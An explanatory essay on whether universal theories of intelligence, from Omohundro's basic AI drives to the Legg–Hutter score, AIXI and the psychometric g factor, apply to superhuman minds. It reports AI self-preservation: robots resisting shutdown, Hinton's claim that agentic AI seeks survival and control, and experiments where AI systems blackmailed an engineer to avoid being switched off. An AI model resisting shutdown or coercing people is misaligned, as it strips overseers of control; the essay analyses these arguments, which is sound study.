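# Whether a universal model of intelligence presumes too much about superhuman minds

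## What is assumed when one theory is applied to every possible mind?

A universal model of intelligence is a theory meant to hold for every intelligent system, whatever it is made of and however it arose. Such models matter most in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Researchers have no such mind to study yet, so they base their predictions on humans and animals, current artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the mathematics of ideal decision-makers. Critics object that some of these predictions attribute features of those sources to minds that may not share them.

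One such prediction is that a superintelligence would protect itself, because any agent with goals would. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, argued at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive", where "agentic" means taking its own actions in pursuit of a goal. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton repeated the point in September 2026, saying that an AI system may act to secure its own survival simply to finish its task.

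The argument predates the systems Hinton had in mind. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a shorter version of the reasoning, which Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed easily. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

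The step works only for a robot that meets several conditions. The first is that the robot picks its actions by their likely results. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Self-Aware Systems, the company under whose name Omohundro published, makes this explicit. The robot there is "rational" and has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. It maximises expected utility, so for each option it weights the value of every possible outcome by its probability, then takes the option with the highest total. This makes the robot an idealised agent, a mathematical decision-maker that chooses optimally by a stated standard, usually without limits on computation. A physical robot may be close to that ideal or far from it.

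Omohundro's argument also assumes that the chess robot's goal extends beyond the game. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only through positions of the game, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space. More computing power lets it look further ahead in the game, but none of the positions it searches involve the off switch. The objection is sound for chess programs but much weaker for systems that act in the world, such as the hundreds of AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, an episode Hinton cites.

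Lastly, the robot needs an internal model that includes its own off switch, and its goals must give it no reason to let itself be switched off. Omohundro allowed for the second condition, since he expected the drives he described to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Hinton has described a case in which more intelligence removes a danger. In his example, a moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. The prediction therefore covers a narrower class of agents than the phrase "any agent with goals" suggests.

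### Human traits and human yardsticks

People often dismiss predictions like Hinton's as anthropomorphism, which is the ascription of human traits to a non-human system without sufficient evidence. *Mind design space*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says that anyone can safely assume a stranger feels happiness, sadness and anger, has sight, and speaks a language. These traits are products of the environments in which human ancestors evolved, so it isn't safe to assume that a machine has them. Somebody who expects an AI system to resist shutdown because it would be afraid of death is making this mistake. Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on fear. If it is wrong, the reason is that it treats a real system as an idealised agent, not that it is anthropomorphic.

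Hinton's proposed remedy is more open to the charge of presuming too much about superhuman minds. He wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI because he thinks a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The proposal itself attributes nothing to any machine, but he also predicts that most systems with such an instinct would not want to lose it. That prediction uses a fact about human mothers in place of evidence about AI.

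Anthropocentrism means treating human abilities or ways of thinking as the standard for all minds, which is possible without ascribing any human trait to a machine. One example is the definition of superintelligence in a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains "of human interest and activity". Such a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and perhaps do so ten times faster. Both the tasks and the competitors are human, so a mind that works nothing like ours could meet the definition, while one with enormous ability only in matters that no person cares about would not. This is a reasonable choice for a report about what AI may do to human society.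 The definition misleads only if readers infer that a system that is better at everything people care about must also be better at everything else.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Talk of "any agent" or "all minds" can cover at least four distinct claims:

- the scale claim, that one scale can measure all minds;
- the choice claim, that all capable minds choose by the same rules;
- the behaviour claim, that capable minds tend towards the same behaviour even when their goals differ;
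- the concept claim, that capable minds form similar concepts of the world.

The prediction about self-protection is an inference from the choice claim to the behaviour claim. It doesn't depend on the scale claim, and it needs only a small part of the concept claim, because the robot must represent its off switch in some way.

A person can accept any one of the four claims and reject the rest. For example, one chess robot, the planner, might calculate the expected result of every move, while another, the copyist, plays whatever human masters most often played in similar positions. If they win equally often against the same opponents, a chess rating measures both on one scale, so the scale claim holds. The other three fail, because the robots choose moves by different rules, only the planner guards its off switch, and the planner encodes positions as future lines of play while the copyist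 encodes them as fragments of old games.

Suppose a second planner replaces the copyist, and this one composes music and values being switched off by midnight above all else. Both planners maximise expected utility, so the choice claim holds. But the game-playing robot protects its off switch, while the composer presses its own. They share few concepts, and there is no agreed way to weigh a won game against a good fugue.

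The behaviour claim can be true on its own. A storytelling system that learned from tales of people fighting to stay alive may guard its off switch in imitation of them. It then behaves as the chess planner does, but without the planner's calculation or concepts, and no common scale ranks the two. The same is true of the concept claim. A robot that comments on chess for an audience may encode pins and passed pawns just as the planner does, yet choose its words by habit, let anyone turn it off, and have a skill that nobody can measure against the planner's.

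These invented cases show only that the claims are logically independent. Evidence for one may still raise the probability of another. If all capable minds did maximise expected utility, for example, the behaviour claim would be much easier to defend. But researchers do separate the claims in practice. Genewein and colleagues place all AI systems on a continuum taken from the Legg–Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the score, co-wrote the report.) In the same report, they are undecided about concepts. They describe N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and coarse abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. Machines that exchange data at far higher rates may not need such abstractions, and may form very different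 ones or none. Genewein and colleagues reply that large models that learn from human data seem able to reason with human abstractions to some degree, but that it is unclear whether this removes the problem.

### Realism and pluralism

The most systematic account of what AI researchers assume on this question is *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). It describes a spectrum from intelligence realism to intelligence pluralism. Because few researchers state their position, the paper infers it from their choices of method and their readings of data.

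Realism, as the paper defines it, holds that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that scientific investigation can discover this process, and that researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how well they approximate it. A realist can accept that a brain and a neural network run different algorithms, as long as both approximate one abstract target, such as the maximum expected utility that the available computation allows. Realism in this sense includes the scale claim and a version of the choice claim. It also combines the idea that intelligence is a real phenomenon with the idea that it is a single, universal capacity. The paper acknowledges that these ideas are separable but treats them as one position because they appear together in AI research.

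Pluralism denies all three assumptions. It holds that intelligence consists of many computational processes with no common measure, that each process makes sense only within the ecological and evolutionary context that shaped it, and that comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

The paper's main example in support of pluralism is the desert ant. An ant foraging on featureless ground finds its way home by path integration, which means it tracks the distances and directions it has travelled and computes the way back from them. The same method would do very badly in a forest, where there are obstacles in the way and landmarks to steer by. Each method of navigation is optimal in its own setting. The pluralist therefore argues that either there is no universal optimum, or what counts as optimal depends on context and the claim to universality fails.

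The realist has a reply. Ants and people use different mechanisms, but both mechanisms are approximate solutions to one abstract problem, that of planning the best path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description which an outside analyst lays over the ant's behaviour, and that ant and human, being different agents in different environments, face different problems. (At this point the paper has the ants following chemical gradients, which does not fit its own account of path integration, though the argument does not turn on it.)

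The realist has a stronger position here than the paper's dilemma suggests, because a single standard can favor path integration in the desert and landmarks in the forest without contradiction. The ant example rules out a single best mechanism for navigation. It leaves open the harder question of whether there is a single correct way to weigh performance in deserts against performance in forests, so that each navigator gets one total score.

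Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, which act with some independence of the central brain. If intelligence can be distributed in this way, it is unclear whether a theory should count the animal, the brain, or each arm as the intelligent system. Realists locate intelligence in the process of optimisation, not in the tissue, and point out that a physically scattered process can still be a single computation. Pluralists object that this assumes what is in dispute, that intelligence exists apart from a particular body in a particular environment. The octopus alone cannot settle the disagreement, but it shows that realists need a principled way to draw an agent's boundary before measuring it. This is a practical problem for a superintelligence that might consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

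Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists define intelligence as whatever cognitive strategy works in its own niche, then nearly every surviving species has it, and the word no longer distinguishes among them. "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing," they write. They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. Danger is the important one here, because a pluralist who thinks it senseless to call a machine more intelligent than a person can still consistently think that the machine could overpower a person.

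Researchers can also hold mixed positions. One may believe that a single universal process underlies all intelligence but test systems domain by domain because no universal measure is feasible yet. Another may believe in many kinds of intelligence but still break each kind down into algorithms.

### When an assumption claims too much

An assumption is presumptuous if it claims more than its evidence or proof covers. A proof covers whatever satisfies its premises, while observations cover the systems researchers observed and, with decreasing confidence, others that resemble them in the relevant ways. Genewein and colleagues describe two routes to knowledge about superintelligence. One extrapolates from below, using present systems and trends, and the other derives bounds from above, using the theory of an ideal agent called AIXI. Either route can lead to overreach. Extrapolation may fail because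 the future system is of a different kind. An upper bound on performance holds for every agent below it, but we can infer little from it about how a particular agent will act.

By this test, "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive" claims too much if its only support is the chess robot. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* more carefully describes self-preservation and power-seeking as "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization", so one can ask whether a given system does that kind of optimization. Formal work also helps because it makes its premises explicit, though its models may be unrealistic. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the original arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered mathematical models in their place.

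The same prediction can also rest on a quite different theory, which covers only systems that imitate people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told an audience in India that the field aimed at rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020 and then "started just imitating human beings". The people whose writing the systems imitate want to stay alive, so the systems are likely to acquire that objective too. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell treats the matter as settled by experiments in which AI systems blackmailed an engineer who they had been led to believe would switch them off. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, gives both explanations. Staying in operation helps a system achieve almost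 any goal, he writes, and imitating human text may reinforce the tendency.

Both theories predict the blackmail, so the experiments cannot show which is correct. This hardly matters for existing systems, but it matters a great deal for a superintelligence, because only the argument from goals, and not Russell's explanation, would apply to a mind that had learned nothing from human text.

Some critics reject this style of reasoning altogether. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, attacks the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, calling it one of a class of "pre-empirical categorical predictions" with a very low success rate. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, has a fair point about track records, but reaching a prediction by reasoning alone does not make it presumptuous. Mathematicians prove theorems that way, and the theorems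 are reliable wherever their premises hold.

A sceptic who says superhuman minds will be nothing like this must meet the same test, because that is also a claim about a whole class of minds nobody has observed. The usual argument, that the space of possible minds is vast and humans occupy a tiny corner of it, counts against "no such mind maximises expected utility" as much as against "every such mind does". Particular organisations will also build a superintelligence by particular methods, quite possibly from human text, rather than draw it at random from that space. The more modest claim that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would try to stop people switching it off needs no theory of minds. But it doesn't justify calling the danger small, because assigning a low probability is also a claim about such minds.

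## Can one formula measure the intelligence of any agent?

Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt to measure all minds on one scale in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed definitions from psychology and AI research, condensed them into one sentence, and turned it into a formula. The sentence reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula depends only on what an agent receives and what it does, not on how the agent works inside, so in principle it applies equally to a person, a dog or a program.

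### From a sentence to a number

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game where the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will switch. The rewards define the agent's goal, so nobody has to state it in words.

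The formula for the Legg–Hutter score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
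- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of program. Weights of this kind form Solomonoff's prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s for predicting sequences. (A prior is a set of probabilities that someone assigns before seeing any evidence.)

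An agent must therefore do well in many environments to score highly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the machine gets little reward in any other. A simple learner that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats reward optimisation as one of six rival definitions. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen argues that we should ask whether such a definition is satisfactory rather than whether it is true. Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to compare agents directly on a single scale, so the test is whether its ranking depends only on the agents.

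One limitation of the score is that it measures the reward an agent collects, not the reward it could collect if it tried. In response to a related worry, Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent never applied its intelligence to any objective, that intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. But this doesn't cover a capable system that ignores the reward signal because it is pursuing something else. Such a system could score low and still be dangerous.

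### How AIXI chooses

Once someone has fixed the weights, some agent has the highest possible score. Hutter named it AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), he credits its ingredients to several thinkers, among them Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, and it proceeds as follows:

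1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by Solomonoff's prior.
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what just happened, and rescales the results. This is Bayes' rule.
3. For each action open to it, it works through all possible futures and calculates the expected total reward, on the assumption that it will keep choosing the best action in light of whatever it learns on the way.
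4. It takes the action with the highest total, and the cycle starts again.

Someone must also decide in advance how much weight to give distant rewards relative to near ones, because no weighting is uniquely correct for tasks that never end.

A small example shows how planning and learning combine. Suppose there are only three hypotheses, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The agent has two levers. The left one gives half a point per pull under every hypothesis, while the right one gives a full point under the 2-bit hypothesis and nothing under the others. With one pull, the left lever is better, because the right one averages only 2/7 of a point. With three pulls, the left lever yields 1.5 points. If the agent tries the right lever first, it has a 2/7 chance of earning 3 points. Otherwise it earns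 nothing on the first pull and switches to the left lever for a total of 1 point, so the average is 11/7, or about 1.57. The agent therefore tries the right lever first and learns from that one pull whether to stay with it. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because it explores whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that it earns the most in every environment. An example from Legg and Hutter shows why no sensible agent could. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to them one by one, and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth, any intelligent player says yes, but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who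 says yes to that note. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

### The same agents on another machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter assume a reference machine, a universal computer on which they count program lengths. It can run any other computer's programs once they are translated, but an environment that takes one short command on one machine may take a long program on another.

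Suppose there are three environments, X, Y and Z, and that a second machine reverses the complexities found on the first.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Complexity (and weight) on machine 1 | Complexity (and weight) on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit (1/2) | 3 bits (1/8) |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits (1/4) | 2 bits (1/4) |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 bits (1/8) | 1 bit (1/2) |

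On machine 1, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.1/8 = 0.5125 and B scores 0.3/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.4875, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, with the same agents and environments, A scores 0.2125 and B scores 0.7125, so B is more intelligent.

The invariance theorem, a standard result, guarantees that complexities measured on two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program. In the example the constant is only two bits. That would be trivial for an object whose shortest description is a million bits long, but the score gives most weight to the environments with the shortest programs, where two bits can decide the order.

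Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily bad. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. If AIXI starts with a probability of 10/11 that it is in the trap, any departure is worth at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a tenth of the maximum from doing so. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the trap and the normal environment produce identical observations while AIXI follows the policy, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the probability of the trap.

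The invariance theorem protects a predictor from a bad prior, but it doesn't protect an agent. A predictor sees the next digit in a sequence whatever it guessed, so evidence gradually overcomes the prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the evidence that would correct its prior. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may guess a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half.

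Leike and Hutter conclude that for any version of the measure, some AIXI built on a different machine scores close to the minimum. They also conclude that for any AIXI there is a version on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some version. Hutter had described the measure as "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric" in 2012, but three years later he and Leike called it "entirely subjective", and AIXI a "relative theory". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

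These results prove that absurd rankings exist, not that an ordinary choice of machine would produce one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the order of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the change to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. That may be right, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a simple or natural machine. One could require that short programs translate in both directions between the machine and a standard one. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude much. If the dogmatic threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, about ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one, and the reverse translation is also short if the ordinary machine and the favoured policy are simple.

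Extra exploration can improve an agent's performance, but the ranking of agents would still depend on the weights. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance over time approaches the optimum whichever machine it starts from. To achieve this, it must take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Why simple environments count for more

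Equal weights are impossible for an infinite set of environments, because they can't add up to 1. Where they are possible, they erase the differences between agents. Suppose a program must predict three binary digits one after another, and all eight sequences are equally likely. Any method will get 1.5 right on average, because whatever digits have come before, the next is 0 in half of the remaining sequences. The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready show more generally that no method beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of certain broad kinds.

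Edmonds concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply because their measure doesn't weight environments equally. They are correct, but if every agent does equally well under equal weights, one agent can outscore another only because the weights favour environments that suit it. The choice of weights therefore needs to be justified.

Legg and Hutter propose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. They observe that intelligence tests already reward its use. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next term.

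The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject this justification in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They accept that simplicity can matter when comparing the computational demands of algorithms, but that is a fact about methods, not the world. They also complain that the word "simplicity" is vague, and that superintelligent machines might disagree about it as much as people do.

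The complaint about vagueness is only half right, since Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen the machine. The other objection is harder to answer. A partial answer is that any probability distribution over infinitely many environments must give tiny probabilities to all but finitely many of them. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so sufficiently complex environments must get little weight under any prior. But this doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall or how to order the first trillion environments, which a prior could still rank from most complex to simplest.

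Dominitz and Manski also point out that averaging over a prior is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty, and that in decision theory it doesn't count as more intelligent than the alternatives. The maximin rule ranks agents by their worst reward. In the table above, B's worst is 0.3 and A's is 0.1, so B ranks higher. The minimax-regret rule ranks agents by the most they can fall short of the best available reward. If A and B are the only candidates, A falls short by as much as 0.8 (in Z) and B by at most 0.6 (in X), so B ranks higher again. Both rules reverse the ranking obtained with machine 1, and neither uses any weights.

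Neither the worst-case rule nor the regret rule can replace the score if the aim is to cover every computable environment. Some environments give no reward to any agent, so all agents tie in the worst case. They also tie on regret, because for any agent there is an environment that gives almost no reward for what the agent is likely to do and the maximum for something else. The rules can distinguish between agents only after someone has narrowed the set of environments. Dominitz and Manski regard the real work of intelligence as specifying a realistic set of possibilities without assuming too much or ignoring credible information.

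### An ideal that nobody can run

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an exact Legg–Hutter score or build AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a program can approach the true value given unlimited time. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable, such as a measure that also counts running time, and choosing a replacement means choosing again how much each environment counts.

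Legg and Hutter respond that a definition doesn't have to work as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This is a good reply to the charge that the score is meaningless, but it doesn't make the theory useful for building anything, and practical progress has been modest. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power would have to grow very rapidly for brute-force approximations to make steady gains in intelligence.

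Incomputability also causes a deeper problem. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, so none of them contains AIXI itself, which is incomputable. AIXI can learn that reward tends to stop after certain events, but it cannot represent the machine that does its calculations as an object that somebody might unplug or alter. It also cannot correctly model another AIXI that it meets. This matters for predictions about self-protection, because the chess robot in Omohundro's argument must represent itself as a machine with an off switch.

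*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, with Hutter again a co-author) extends the theory to deal with this. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. These predictions are sure to converge on the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses. That condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that make predictions about this one. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, a mathematical construction that lets idealised agents reason about one another without contradiction.

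The change affects what the ideal agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When two copies of the same program play each other, classical game theory treats their choices as independent and recommends defection. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and cooperates. Two ideal agents with the same rewards can act in opposite ways, depending on whether the theorist models the agent as separate from the world or as part of it. The extension answers the objection that AIXI cannot model itself, but it weakens any claim that the mathematics defines a single ideal mind. The new agents also start from a Solomonoff prior, so the theorist must still choose a reference machine.

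### What the upper bound covers

Genewein and colleagues defend a modest use of the score, which they call "not literal". They want formal grounding for the question of what happens as one assesses intelligence on larger and larger classes of tasks. They list AIXI's shortcomings, including its incomputability and its inability to model itself, for which they cite the embedded extension. They also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. They are less convincing on the reference machine. They say people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed overhead, though it may matter in practice. That argument relies on the invariance theorem, which Leike and Hutter showed gives no such reassurance for agents.

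The modest use doesn't always depend on the weights. If one system earns more reward than another in every environment of some class, it has the higher average whatever weights those environments are given. Superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues describe it comes close to meeting this condition, because it outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. The claim that it is better than people at those tasks would hardly depend on the choice of reference machine.

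A ranking of agents that covers every computable environment must depend on how those environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that, in this class, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one for its choice and gives the other nothing from then on. So for any superintelligence, there is some environment in which a trivial program beats it, and some choice of weights that ranks the program higher.

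The upper bound still places some limit on finite superhuman systems. Once someone has fixed the reference machine and the value of distant rewards, no system can score higher than AIXI, whether it is a brain, a program or a collective of millions of copies. Solomonoff's method of prediction has the lowest total error on average over all computable environments. Both proofs cover every agent, including minds that nobody has built, but they concern averages. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI must eventually win as the set broadens, given the same training data.

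The bound doesn't show how far above humans an agent could score. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and suspected that people might not rank far above some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The bound also doesn't show what score an agent could reach with a given amount of computing power.

We can infer even less from the score about how a high-scoring system would behave. Leike and Hutter show that a finite program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early moves in a table and then repeating one arbitrary action forever, because discounting makes the later rewards almost worthless. The table would be far too large to build, and nobody could calculate its entries. But such a program exists mathematically, so an agent can score nearly the maximum without planning or holding beliefs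 about its environment. To predict that a real superhuman system would plan as AIXI does, we need evidence about how that system works.

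## Do animals, people and machines lie on a single scale of intelligence?

The Legg–Hutter score starts from a definition of intelligence, whereas psychologists started from test results and looked for a pattern. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, count this pattern, the "positive manifold", among the most replicated findings in the psychology of individual differences. If it also held across species and machines, that would be evidence that one scale can measure all minds.

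### From correlations to one number

The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of what scores on different cognitive tests have in common. To extract it, researchers give several tests to many individuals and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between individuals as possible. (Factor analysis, a closely related method, models only the variation that the tests share.) Each individual's weighted sum is its general score. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a study of mice, applied these steps to how quickly each mouse learned several tasks. The resulting scores estimate each mouse's ability relative to the others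 in the sample.

Researchers usually report the strength of g as a share of the total variance, which is easy to misread because the share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. Four unrelated tests therefore give a share of 25%, and an average correlation of 0.19 raises it to 39%. *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* reports a first component that accounted for 39.93% of the variance in four short tests from a large British health study, where the correlations ranged in strength from 0.12 to 0.39 and averaged 0.19. With ten tests, the same average correlation would give a share of 27%, and a share of 40% would need an average correlation of about 0.33.

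For people in general, Burkart and colleagues put the share at around 40%, while Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, put it at about half. The general score stays fairly stable when the tests change. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* compared a general score from the health study's eleven brief, unsupervised tests with one from well-validated tests under standard conditions, and found a correlation of 0.83. It cites earlier work in which general scores from three entirely different sets of tests correlated at 0.99 or more, and another study in which five such scores correlated at 0.77 or more. Different sets of tests therefore rank people in a similar order. According to Burkart and colleagues, g also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their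 own.

### A common factor without a common cause

The correlations between test scores don't establish that people differ in the amount they have of some single thing, such as mental processing power. Burkart and colleagues describe a "mutualism" model, proposed by van der Maas and others, in which the mind begins with independent processes that strengthen one another as a child develops. A good memory might make it easier to learn words, for example, and a large vocabulary might make it easier to follow an argument. By adulthood all the scores correlate and the analysis yields a strong g, although no single ability produced it. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

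Some evidence suggests that g has a physical basis. It correlates with brain size and cortical thickness. Its correlation with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, averages 0.72. But g seems to depend on the whole brain rather than any one part, which fits mutualism as well as it fits a single cause.

For comparisons between kinds of mind, a more important limitation is that g describes a population. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g doesn't measure how general any one agent is. A group of clones with identical scores would have no variation, and so no g to extract, however capable they were.

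### Mice among mice

Researchers have reported a g factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, which gives the typical share as around 40%. This is similar to the human figure, but weak correlations can produce it, as the formula shows. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence. Four tests with that average correlation would still give a share of 39%.

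The share of variance that a first component explains can be misleading. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* found that in pheasants, the first component explained 35% of the variance across four traits, but it would explain 25% even if the traits were unrelated. The correlations between traits were weak, some were negative, and birds that scored higher on this component tended to do worse at telling visual patterns apart.

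Poor measurement might explain some of the weakness in the correlations, because an animal's score can depend on how hungry or nervous it was that day. If half the variance in each test is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. The British health study's tests had an average correlation of 0.19, yet a general score from its five baseline tests correlated at 0.74 with one from well-validated tests. The average that Poirier and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a substantial g in some species and none in others.

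Even a strong g in every species wouldn't place all species on one scale, because each g ranks individuals only against others of their own species. It can't show how far a clever mouse is below a dull person, or whether that question makes sense. Researchers need to compare species directly, and the results so far conflict. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports positive correlations across species between measures such as tool use, innovation and social learning. By contrast, *A Modular Mind* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons took the same tests of physical and social understanding. The differences between the two species varied by domain in a way that no general factor could explain.

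A similar g in two species may also come from different processes. To solve the tests, animals may rely more on learned associations and people more on rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but rightly treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence validates it.

### The general factor in AI models

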